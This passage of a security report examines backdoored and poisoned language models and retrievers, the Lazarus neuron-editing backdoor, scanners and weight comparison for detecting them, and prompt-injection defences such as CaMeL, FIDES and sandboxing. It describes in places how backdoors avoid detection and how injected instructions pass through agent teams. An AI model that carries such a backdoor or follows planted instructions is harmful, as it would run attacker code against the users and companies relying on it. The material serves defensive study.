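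Reviewing data before it is stored catches only the problems a reviewer can recognise. A reviewer should notice a maintenance page that suddenly downloads a script from an unknown server, but might miss a code example that lacks a check. An assistant's user is also unlikely to study every note it tries to save. Reviewers can't see the danger in text that is harmless by itself. The RAG survey by Tran and colleagues describes BALD, an attack that fine-tunes a model to behave unsafely when a retrieved document contains a trigger. The document might contain nothing else suspicious.

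The retriever can also have a backdoor. In TrojanRAG, which the survey also covers, the attacker trains the retriever to fetch chosen documents whenever a request contains the trigger. A company that downloads an embedding model for retrieval therefore needs to know that model's source, as it does for the language model.

If a poisoned document reaches the model, the application can still limit its influence by having the model answer from each retrieved document separately and keeping the most common answer. If one of five documents is poisoned, the four sound answers form the majority. An attacker who prepared a single persuasive document, as in ToxicRAG, would have to place three among the five.

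Voting assumes that the other four documents answer the question. In the operations assistant, perhaps only one page explains how to clear old logs, and that is the page the attacker changed, so no other answer can outvote it. Voting also works best on short answers. Five correct commands might all be worded differently, and the application would need a way to tell which are equivalent. The model also has to run five times, and voting can't answer a question that depends on combining two documents.

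Voting also does not protect against a backdoor in the model itself. If the user's request contains the trigger, all five inputs contain it too, and all five answers may contain the payload.

Other defences act elsewhere in retrieval. Tran and colleagues group them by whether they improve the search, push suspicious documents down the ranking, help the model reason about bad evidence, or trace a wrong answer to its source. Tracing helps only after the damage is done, but it shows the company which document to delete. The protection can be partial. Even with CodeGuarder, at least 40% of attacks succeeded on every model tested. A fair test of such a defence also measures how often the application still gets ordinary requests right, because an application that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero.

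### Searching a model for its trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor is harder to find than malware in a model's files because the model has learned the behaviour, so there is no malicious code to scan for.

Behavioural tests miss a backdoor unless they include its trigger, so testers should try inputs that an attacker might expect the company to give the model, such as the company's name, file paths and server names. They can also set the test machine's clock forward, in case the trigger is a future date.

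Microsoft has developed a scanner that tries to find the trigger without guessing. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes how it exploits the tendency of models to memorise training examples:

1. The researchers prompt the model to reproduce text it has memorised. A poisoned model often leaks whole poisoning examples, including the trigger.
2. They test pieces of the leaked text on the model and look for internal signals that appear when a trigger is present.
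3. They use these signals to identify likely triggers.

Trying every possible combination of tokens would take too much computing. The leaked text reduces the search to a manageable number of candidates.

According to AI-Radar's *Microsoft svela metodo per stanare backdoor dormienti in modelli AI*, researchers tested Microsoft's backdoor scanner on 47 models with backdoors. It detected about 88% of those that produced a fixed output and reconstructed working triggers for most of those that wrote vulnerable code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

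The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner needs the model's files, so a company can't use it on models available only through a provider's service. It also works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, as with Hu and colleagues' fixed command. It might not work as well on the formatting trigger in *Poison with Style*, because that trigger is a pattern across a whole file rather than a phrase the model could leak.

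### A backdoor without poisoned data

An attacker who can edit a model's weights can create a backdoor without poisoned data. In *Lazare, veni foras* (Microsoft, November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues did this by editing fewer than ten neurons in a finished model, a method they call Lazarus. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea in February 2026.

A neuron in this setting is a small unit with incoming weights, which determine when it becomes active, and outgoing weights, which determine which tokens it makes more likely. The layer adds up what its neurons contribute:

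layer output = a₁(h)w₁ + a₂(h)w₂ + … + aₙ(h)wₙ

Here h is the layer's input, each a is a neuron's activity and each w is that neuron's outgoing weights. Some neurons are dormant, with activity close to zero on almost all input, so the model behaves much the same without them. Lazarus changes a few of these neurons in the last such layer. They stay almost inactive on ordinary input, but when the trigger appears, each one pushes the model towards one token of the payload. A payload needs about as many neurons as it has tokens, so a short download command needs only a few.

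Zeng and colleagues fitted the edits on recorded agent sessions and tested them with a harmless payload. The trigger in these tests appeared in a tool's output or in the assistant's earlier text.

| Model | Neurons edited | Sessions used to fit the edit | Payload predicted with trigger | Payload predicted without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% |
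| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% |

These rates measure how often the model predicted the payload at the right point in a recorded session, not how often an agent acting freely would have run it. The attacker also has to match the command format that a particular agent framework expects. A single edit meant to work across formats produced the exact action in 26% and 75% of cases for two frameworks it had been fitted to, and in 40% for one it hadn't.

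Standard test scores showed little sign of the edits. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and each of two edited versions completed 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so the gap of four could easily be due to chance. On the 2026 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the original solved 65.8% on average, and the edited versions solved 65.4% and 65.8%.

This attack edits the model's weights after training, so clean training data can't prevent it. Provenance records for the corpus would not show the edit, and a data filter would find no poisoned documents. Trigger search may also work poorly, because the model never trained on poisoned documents that it could leak. The attacker needs write access to the weights, which could come from a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers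 demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. An attacker could also publish an edited copy of an open-weight model for people to download. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

### Looking for edits without the original

The edited neurons have unusual weights, which a defender can search for. Zeng and colleagues collected 114 edited models and 103 unedited ones, and had two of the strongest available models inspect each for tampering. The auditing models could examine the weights of each model and run it, but they had no original to compare it with and at most two hours.

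| Auditor | Models inspected | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

A verdict of "edited" from either auditor was good evidence of tampering. Astra never declared a model clean, so its verdicts couldn't rule out tampering. Opus 5.5 readily declared models clean, including 47 of the 114 that had been edited.

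The researchers then built a simpler detector from five measurements of the weights, some of them based on what the AI auditors had looked for. It caught 32 of 35 edited models in a test set (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). At those rates, a public collection of 10,000 models that included 10 edited ones would produce about 9 correct alarms and 967 false ones. The detector could help people choose which models to inspect more closely, but a flag alone wouldn't be enough reason to reject a model.

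In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, objects that Microsoft's announcement gives no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. The paper does give rates, but for edits the researchers made themselves, and the same three base models and editing method appear in both the training and test sets. This makes it harder to answer his other objection, that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch one that an attacker designed to avoid it.

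### Comparing weights with a known original

A defender who has a trusted copy of the original can subtract one set of weights from the other. For each neuron n, the size of the change is

dₙ = ‖received weights − original weights‖

In an exact copy, every dₙ is zero, and comparing hashes of the two files is enough to confirm this. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a fine-tuned model will never match its original exactly. However, Help Net Security reports that legitimate fine-tuning tends to change weights broadly, while implanting neurons changes a few weights by a large amount. Microsoft recommends comparing the weights before deployment and after every update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the paper's authors, says that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe.

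The comparison shows only what has changed since the original. If a developer unknowingly trained a model on Hu and colleagues' poison, the backdoor would be in the first version the developer released. Every unaltered copy would match that version exactly, with dₙ equal to zero throughout. A company could compare the model with a version from before it was trained on the poison, but poison in pretraining data is present almost from the start, and by the end of training every weight has changed.

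Poisoned fine-tuning is also difficult to spot by comparing weights. Fine-tuning a model on vulnerable code may change its weights as broadly as fine-tuning it on harmless examples, so the comparison would show that the model was fine-tuned but not what it learned.

Zeng and colleagues recommend digitally signed records of a model's origin and later changes. These let a buyer confirm who released the model and detect anything altered since, but they don't show that the model is safe. A developer who hasn't noticed a backdoor will sign the poisoned model in good faith, and an insider who edits the weights before the model is signed will get a valid signature for the edited version.

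### What official guidance recommends

The main public guidance agrees on checking data but differs on what to do about a model that may already contain poison.

| Subject | NSA and partners | NIST | OWASP (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Hashes, signed revisions, a check before each training run | Hashes checked on download | Version control for datasets |
| Sources | Trusted sources and formal certification from suppliers | Provenance information for data and models | Vetting of suppliers and a machine-readable list of a model's components |
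| Filtering | Recommended, as a best effort | Possible, but poison may be very hard to find | Anomaly detection |
| A model that may be poisoned | Assurances from its developer | Treat it as an untrusted part of the system | Attack it in tests and watch for anomalous output |

The NSA's guidance is the most detailed on handling data. In the certificates it describes, a supplier attests only that the data is free from known compromise, so a supplier who failed to detect poisoned data can honestly sign one.

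The NSA's advice on monitoring is poorly suited to detecting backdoors. It suggests that gradual changes in accuracy probably come from data drift, meaning ordinary changes in the input over time, and that abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack. But a backdoor with a rare trigger may not affect average accuracy at all, and the slow-drift attacks on agents' memories that researchers simulated in Canada would look like ordinary data drift.

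Later guidance focuses more on the data agents read while running. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* summarises a document that agencies from the same four countries and Canada published on May 1, 2026. The document warns that external data sources, tools and memory systems give attackers more ways in, and it advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) describes an NSA guide from the same year as advice on defending networks against attackers who use AI, not on poisoned data.

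NIST's advice on models is the most useful for a company that buys a model and can't inspect its training data. NIST recommends designing the application to limit the harm that attacker-controlled output can do. It also mentions research on finding backdoors inside a model and detecting triggers in its input, but the recommendation doesn't depend on either succeeding.

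## Controls between model output and execution

A company that treats its model as untrusted, as NIST advises, has to limit what the model's output can do. These controls act on the last two conditions for a successful attack, which are an unchecked path to a sink and permissions that let the code do damage. Most of them, though not taint tracking, work the same way wherever the poisoned data is.

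The controls at the top of this table can stop the attacker from running code if the developer builds them correctly. The controls at the bottom only make each attempt less likely to succeed, so they help less against an attacker who can try many times.

| Control | What it guarantees if it works | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sink | Nothing runs the model's text | Mislead the person who reads it |
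| Named actions with validated values | Only operations on the list run | Cause a wrong operation from the list |
| Parameterised queries and output encoding | A value can't become a command | Supply a wrong value |
| Taint tracking at run time | Untrusted data can't choose an important action | Use a poisoned planning model, or data with the wrong label |
| Isolation | Code can't reach anything outside the sandbox | Use everything inside it |
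| Limited permissions and network access | Code can't do what its account can't do | Use whatever access remains |
| Approval | Nothing for certain | Get a harmful action past the reviewer |

### Removing the sink

The surest control is to build the application without any component that runs the model's text. If the operations assistant only displayed its suggested command, poisoned data couldn't make the backend run anything, though an engineer might still paste the command into a terminal.

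Many applications contain a sink, or dangerous operation, that their purpose doesn't require. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers, which offer tools to models. Only 5.0% of the tools were mainly for running terminal commands. Yet in 81% of the 53 MCP server flaws they collected, untrusted input could reach a sink.

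Developers sometimes use a shell for jobs that don't need one. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) found an example in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer. Its tool for writing files inserted the file's path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights, so a crafted path could run other commands too. The developers could have used an ordinary file-writing function, which treats the path only as a path. An attacker might still have overwritten other files, but couldn't have run commands through the path.

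### The operations assistant with named actions

The company can replace its operations assistant's shell tool with four actions that its developers write in advance. The model selects an action and supplies a few values, and the backend checks both.

| Action | Values from the model | What the backend checks |
|---|---|---|
| Show disk use | Server | The server is in the company's inventory and the engineer may manage it |
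| Clear old logs | Server, minimum age in days | The same, and the age is a whole number from 30 to 365 |
| Restart a service | Server, service | The same as for disk use, and the service is installed on that server |
| Call an engineer | A short message | The message is below a length limit and appears as plain text |

The backend rejects any other action and any value that fails a check. It sets the log folder itself, so the model can't choose a different one. It passes each value to a prepared program as a separate argument and never joins the values into a shell command.

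If the model reads the poisoned maintenance page, it can no longer carry out the extra step of downloading and running a script, because no action downloads anything or accepts a command as a value. If the model writes the command anyway, because of the page or a backdoor, the backend rejects it.

The attacker can still do harm through a permitted action. The page might falsely claim that a full disk on a web server calls for a restart of the main database. The model requests that restart, every check passes because the server, service and engineer are all valid, and the database goes down during the busiest hour. An attacker who had already broken in by other means might use the log action instead, since it could delete evidence more than 30 days old.

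More checks can narrow this gap. The engineer could choose the server from a menu, so that the model's output doesn't determine which one is restarted. The backend could also refuse to restart the only working copy of a service. But whether a restart is appropriate can change from day to day, and a fixed rule can't cover every case.

The redesign also makes the assistant less useful. The original could attempt any repair that a shell command could perform, but the new version has to call an engineer for anything the developers didn't anticipate.

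### Checking values, queries and displayed text

A named action is safe only if the application properly checks the values passed to it. Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages into formatted text, originally checked only that a web address wasn't empty, so an attacker could make it fetch private pages on its own network. Shi and colleagues describe a repair that rejected private addresses and anything other than ordinary web links. A user then pointed out that the new check was minimal and could be bypassed in ways already known from another project. The redesigned assistant avoids this problem by accepting only servers on an approved list, so its developers don't have to think of every bad value.

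Some values, such as a customer's name in a database search, can't come from a list. OWASP recommends parameterised queries for these. The developer writes the query with gaps for the values, which the application sends to the database separately. The database treats each value as data even if it contains text that looks like a command.

Parameterized queries don't help when the model writes the whole query, because the model then chooses the command as well as the values. A developer could instead write the 20 queries that users need most and let the model choose one. This applies the named-action design to a database.

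When an application displays a model's answer on a web page, output encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning to the browser, so a script in the answer appears as text instead of running. The right encoding depends on the destination, since text that is safe in a web page may be unsafe in a database query. OWASP also recommends a content security policy, which limits where a page may load scripts from. This gives some protection if the developer forgets to encode an answer.

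Shi and colleagues' defence, SpellSmith, adds security guidance to the tool descriptions that the model reads, and has the model review each call before making it. Only 0.13% of attacks succeeded in a test with 792 malicious prompts. However, the model still decides whether to make each call, and a backdoor might cause it to ignore the guidance and approve its own call.

### How CaMeL and FIDES work

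Some assistants need to combine tools in more ways than a short list of actions allows. Two systems from 2025 let a model do this while limiting the influence of untrusted data. Both use one model to plan and a separate one to read untrusted text, an idea the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed CaMeL. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its design, which works like this:

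1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. It hasn't seen any emails, web pages or other data that the tools will return.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result in a variable, with a record of where the data came from and who may read it.
3. If the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, a second model extracts it. This quarantined model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable that the planning model never sees.
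4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the developer's policy to the tool, its values and the records attached to them. It then allows or blocks the call.

If a web page tells the agent to email a file to a stranger, the instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send email. At worst, that model puts false information in a variable.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Microsoft's system, FIDES. It plans one step at a time, so it can adapt to some of what it finds:

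1. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and records who may read it.
2. If a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also read the contents directly, but the conversation then becomes untrusted.
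4. FIDES checks each tool call against a policy before making it.

Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The paper writes the combination of two labels with the symbol ⊔:

T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U

In the strict version of the policy, an action with important consequences can go ahead only if

label of the decision ⊔ labels of all the values = T

A developer can relax the restriction on untrusted data for some values. For example, a message may contain untrusted text as long as the decision to send it and the choice of recipient are trusted.

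Some tasks must use untrusted data, such as checking whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to one item from a fixed list. An answer from a list of n items carries at most log₂ n bits, so a choice among the operations assistant's four actions carries at most two bits. An attacker can still change the choice but can't fit a command into it. Willison describes a similar pattern on his blog, in which a separate agent reads each file and reports only whether it is a relevant invoice.

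### Security and usefulness in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which some of the data contains prompt injections. Here are the results with GPT-4o, with the completion rates measured when no attack was present:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
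| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even on the basic agent. FIDES also hides untrusted data, which lets the agent complete more tasks without breaking the policy. With the four groups weighted equally, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the basic agent with checks and 84% for the unprotected agent. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's result on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

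The zeros come from the researchers' review of the results. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted 3 successful attacks against FIDES with checks and 20 against the basic agent with checks. The researchers excluded calls that the policy had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed the wording of an answer without changing what the agent did. A false answer doesn't run code, though it can still harm someone who believes it.

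The labels were also unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A real company doesn't know in advance where the attacks will be, so it has to work out for itself which fields to mark. The evaluation left out the restricted answers, so it doesn't show how well they work.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents. They found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the team. In one test, a database agent returned records containing a planted instruction. A coordinating agent correctly treated the records as data, but included a summary of them in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the records to the attacker.

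The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two parts, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 trials for each model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
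| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might succeed. They also turned off the policies on individual tool calls, so the results measure only how well CaMeL keeps untrusted data from changing the plan.

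On 112 industrial tasks from another benchmark, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one further point for those two models. The loss therefore seems to shrink as models improve. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add a prompt.

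### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call just before making it, so a plan can run for a long time before the interpreter blocks a late step. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan first. It turns the plan into a map of every order in which the steps could run, then tests the map against rules about sequence. One rule, for a team that responds to security incidents, requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network:

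Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host))

If a route through the plan breaks the rule, CaMeLoT prompts the planning model with that route to get a corrected plan. CaMeLoT also checks routes that might never occur, particularly in loops, so it sometimes blocks a safe plan.

ACE, a system by Li, Mallick and colleagues, also checks plans in advance. It makes an abstract plan from trusted information alone before choosing which installed apps will carry it out, so a malicious app can't influence the plan. While the plan runs, ACE limits what each app can read and do.

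### Poison in a document and in the planning model

CaMeL and FIDES protect well against a poisoned document if the company has labelled it as untrusted. Under CaMeL, the poisoned maintenance page couldn't add a download step because the planning model would finish the plan before any tool fetched the page.

However, the operations assistant is supposed to follow maintenance pages. Costa and colleagues met the same conflict in banking tasks that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked most of these tasks, as intended. The paper gives a corporate database as an example of a trusted source, but if the company labelled its own pages as trusted to avoid the conflict, the attacker's edit would be trusted too. A safer arrangement combines FIDES with the redesigned assistant, so the quarantined model reads the page and can only choose one of the four actions.

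A backdoor in the planning model is a different problem. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trusted, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that CaMeL makes the same assumption. Neither group tested a poisoned planning model, so what follows is an inference from how the systems work.

Suppose an engineer's request contains an ordinary trigger, such as a file path with the company's name in it, and the assistant still has a shell tool. The attack would go like this:

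1. The system labels the request as trusted, because it comes from the user.
2. The trigger activates the backdoor, and the planning model writes the attacker's command.
3. No untrusted data has entered the conversation, so the command gets a trusted label.
4. The policy allows the call, and the shell runs the command.

CaMeLoT's rules give the most trusted label to any text that the planning model writes directly into its plan. The attacker's command would be in that text, so a rule that checks only where data came from would not reject the plan, although a rule against all downloads could.

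If the attacker instead planted a rare trigger in a support ticket, the planning model wouldn't receive the ticket, so the trigger couldn't activate that model's backdoor. If the quarantined model had the same backdoor, it might write the command, but the command would be untrusted data and the strict policy would stop it from reaching the shell. Of the two versions of Hu and colleagues' attack, CaMeL and FIDES should therefore block only the one that worked less often in the researchers' tests.

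Labelling everything the planning model writes as untrusted would close this gap but also block every important action, so the company needs to check the action itself. Limited to the four named actions, a backdoored planning model could restart the wrong server but couldn't run a download command, whatever label the command had.

### Why coding agents keep their shell

A coding agent can't work from a short list of safe actions, because programmers want it to write new programs and run them. Even an action called "run the tests" can execute any code, since the agent may have just written the tests.

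CaMeL-style planning is also poorly suited to programming, because the planning model has to write its program before seeing the code and error messages that a programmer needs to decide what to change.

Developers can still remove the ability to execute code from some tasks. An agent that only reviews code may not need to run it, and one that edits documentation doesn't need a package installer. For tasks that do require execution, developers have to assume that harmful code may run and limit what it can access.

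### What a sandbox stops and what it exposes

A sandbox runs code in an environment separate from the rest of the computer. If a poisoned model writes a command that deletes every file, it deletes only the sandbox's files, and the company can start again with a clean copy of the sandbox. Many sandboxes are containers, which share the core of the computer's operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which usually makes it harder for code to break out.

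A sandbox doesn't protect anything inside it. The bytebot flaw gave an attacker full administrator rights inside a container, though not control of the whole computer. Because bytebot operates a desktop inside that container, the attacker could use any files and logged-in accounts there.

A coding agent's sandbox may contain the company's source code, along with passwords or tokens for downloading private packages and submitting changes. Code running in the sandbox can read and use these. It may also be able to reach a test database or other machines on the company's network. If the agent works directly on a folder that the programmer also uses, changes to that folder remain after the sandbox is gone. Malicious code added there can then run on the programmer's own machine.

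A company can limit the damage from an attacker's code by running each task in a new sandbox that contains only the files the task needs. It can also keep access tokens outside the sandbox. For example, a separate service could hold the token for submitting code and accept only proposed changes to one project. The attacker's code could still propose a bad change, but it couldn't steal the token and use it elsewhere.

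### Permissions and network access

Least privilege limits the damage when a check or a sandbox fails. NVIDIA recommends narrow-purpose tools over tools that perform many functions. The redesigned assistant's backend, for example, needs an account that can only restart certain services and delete old logs. If someone finds a flaw in the log action, that account still can't read customer records or create new users.

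Limits on network access would stop the fixed command in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which has to download a script, but not a payload that contains all the code it needs or one that only deletes files.

Most coding agents need network access to install packages. The packages in Pandex's test came from public registries, so a company that blocked all connections except those to a public registry could still receive code from an attacker who had claimed an abandoned package name. The company's own registry of reviewed packages would give better protection, but someone would have to review each package.

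### Approval by people and by models

Many agents need a person's approval before running a command. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot's chat in Visual Studio Code can read data without approval but needs it for other tool calls. A reviewer can notice a problem that no rule covers, such as a database restart in the middle of a sale.

Reviewers may stop reading, however, when an agent interrupts them all day. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and try to reduce it by asking less often. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and tells the planning model what the security policies are, so it can look for a plan that doesn't need approval. These are the results on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini:

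| Agent | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every important action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, asks only when a call fails a policy check | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

Fewer requests should let people give each one more attention, but this experiment doesn't show that they make better decisions, because no people took part. The researchers assumed that a reviewer would approve every call needed for a legitimate task and stop every attack.

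PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a document once instead of approving each action based on it. For an email containing ten tasks, the user then answers one question rather than ten. But if the user endorses a document by mistake, every action that follows from it becomes trusted. An engineer who endorsed the poisoned maintenance page after a quick look would remove the protection that FIDES provides.

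The application should show the reviewer the exact action and the source of the data behind it, and shouldn't rely on the model's summary. In NVIDIA's Codex test, the summary of the change left out the delay that the attack had added. The redesigned assistant makes review easier, since an engineer can understand "restart the main database" at a glance, while a long shell command may take several minutes to check. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of review screens to future work.

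Automatic approval, in which a model decides whether a command is safe, has also failed in tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. In the article, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI objects to agents that combine untrusted data, command execution and access to sensitive systems, and rely only on a model's judgement for protection. He recommends separating these capabilities and adding stronger controls that apply while the agent runs. Automatic approval can still save people from reviewing harmless commands, but a company should expect it to miss some harmful ones.

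### Finding unsafe paths before release

Developers can also search an application's code for unchecked paths to a sink before anyone uses the application. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that marks certain data as tainted, including tool parameters and the replies from some model calls, and looks for places where that data reaches a dangerous operation. Unlike PRISM, it can find a path that a backdoor would exploit, because it treats those replies as tainted.

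Agent Audit also checks for exposed passwords and for MCP settings that give a tool too much access. Its evaluation used 22 samples containing 42 known flaws.

| Scanner | Flaws found | False alarms | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 6 | 87.0% |
| Bandit | 11 | 0 | 100% |
| Semgrep | 10 | 0 | 100% |

Agent Audit found all 19 flaws in the group that covers injection and remote code execution. But its developers chose the samples, and there were only 22. The comparison also favours Agent Audit because many of the flaws involved passwords or MCP settings, and the two general-purpose scanners largely missed those.

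More seriously, Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, so it could miss the longer paths that Liu and colleagues found in frameworks unless the last function looked dangerous by itself. It also works mainly on Python and checks other languages only for suspicious text.

VIPER-MCP follows data across functions to look for a path from a tool's values to a sink. It then writes requests for a real agent, tracks how far each one gets along the path, and revises the requests until one reaches the sink or the attempt ends without success. It reports only the flaws it has exploited.

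In a comparison with two other scanners for MCP servers, VIPER-MCP had no false positives and missed 7.7% of the flaws. The other two had false-positive rates between 24.6% and 43.1% and missed between 63.8% and 73.1% of the flaws. Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 public repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws.

That is about one flaw for every 376 repositories, but other repositories may also be unsafe. VIPER-MCP looks for only three kinds of flaw, and it skips tools that are meant to run commands, so it wouldn't report the operations assistant's original shell tool.
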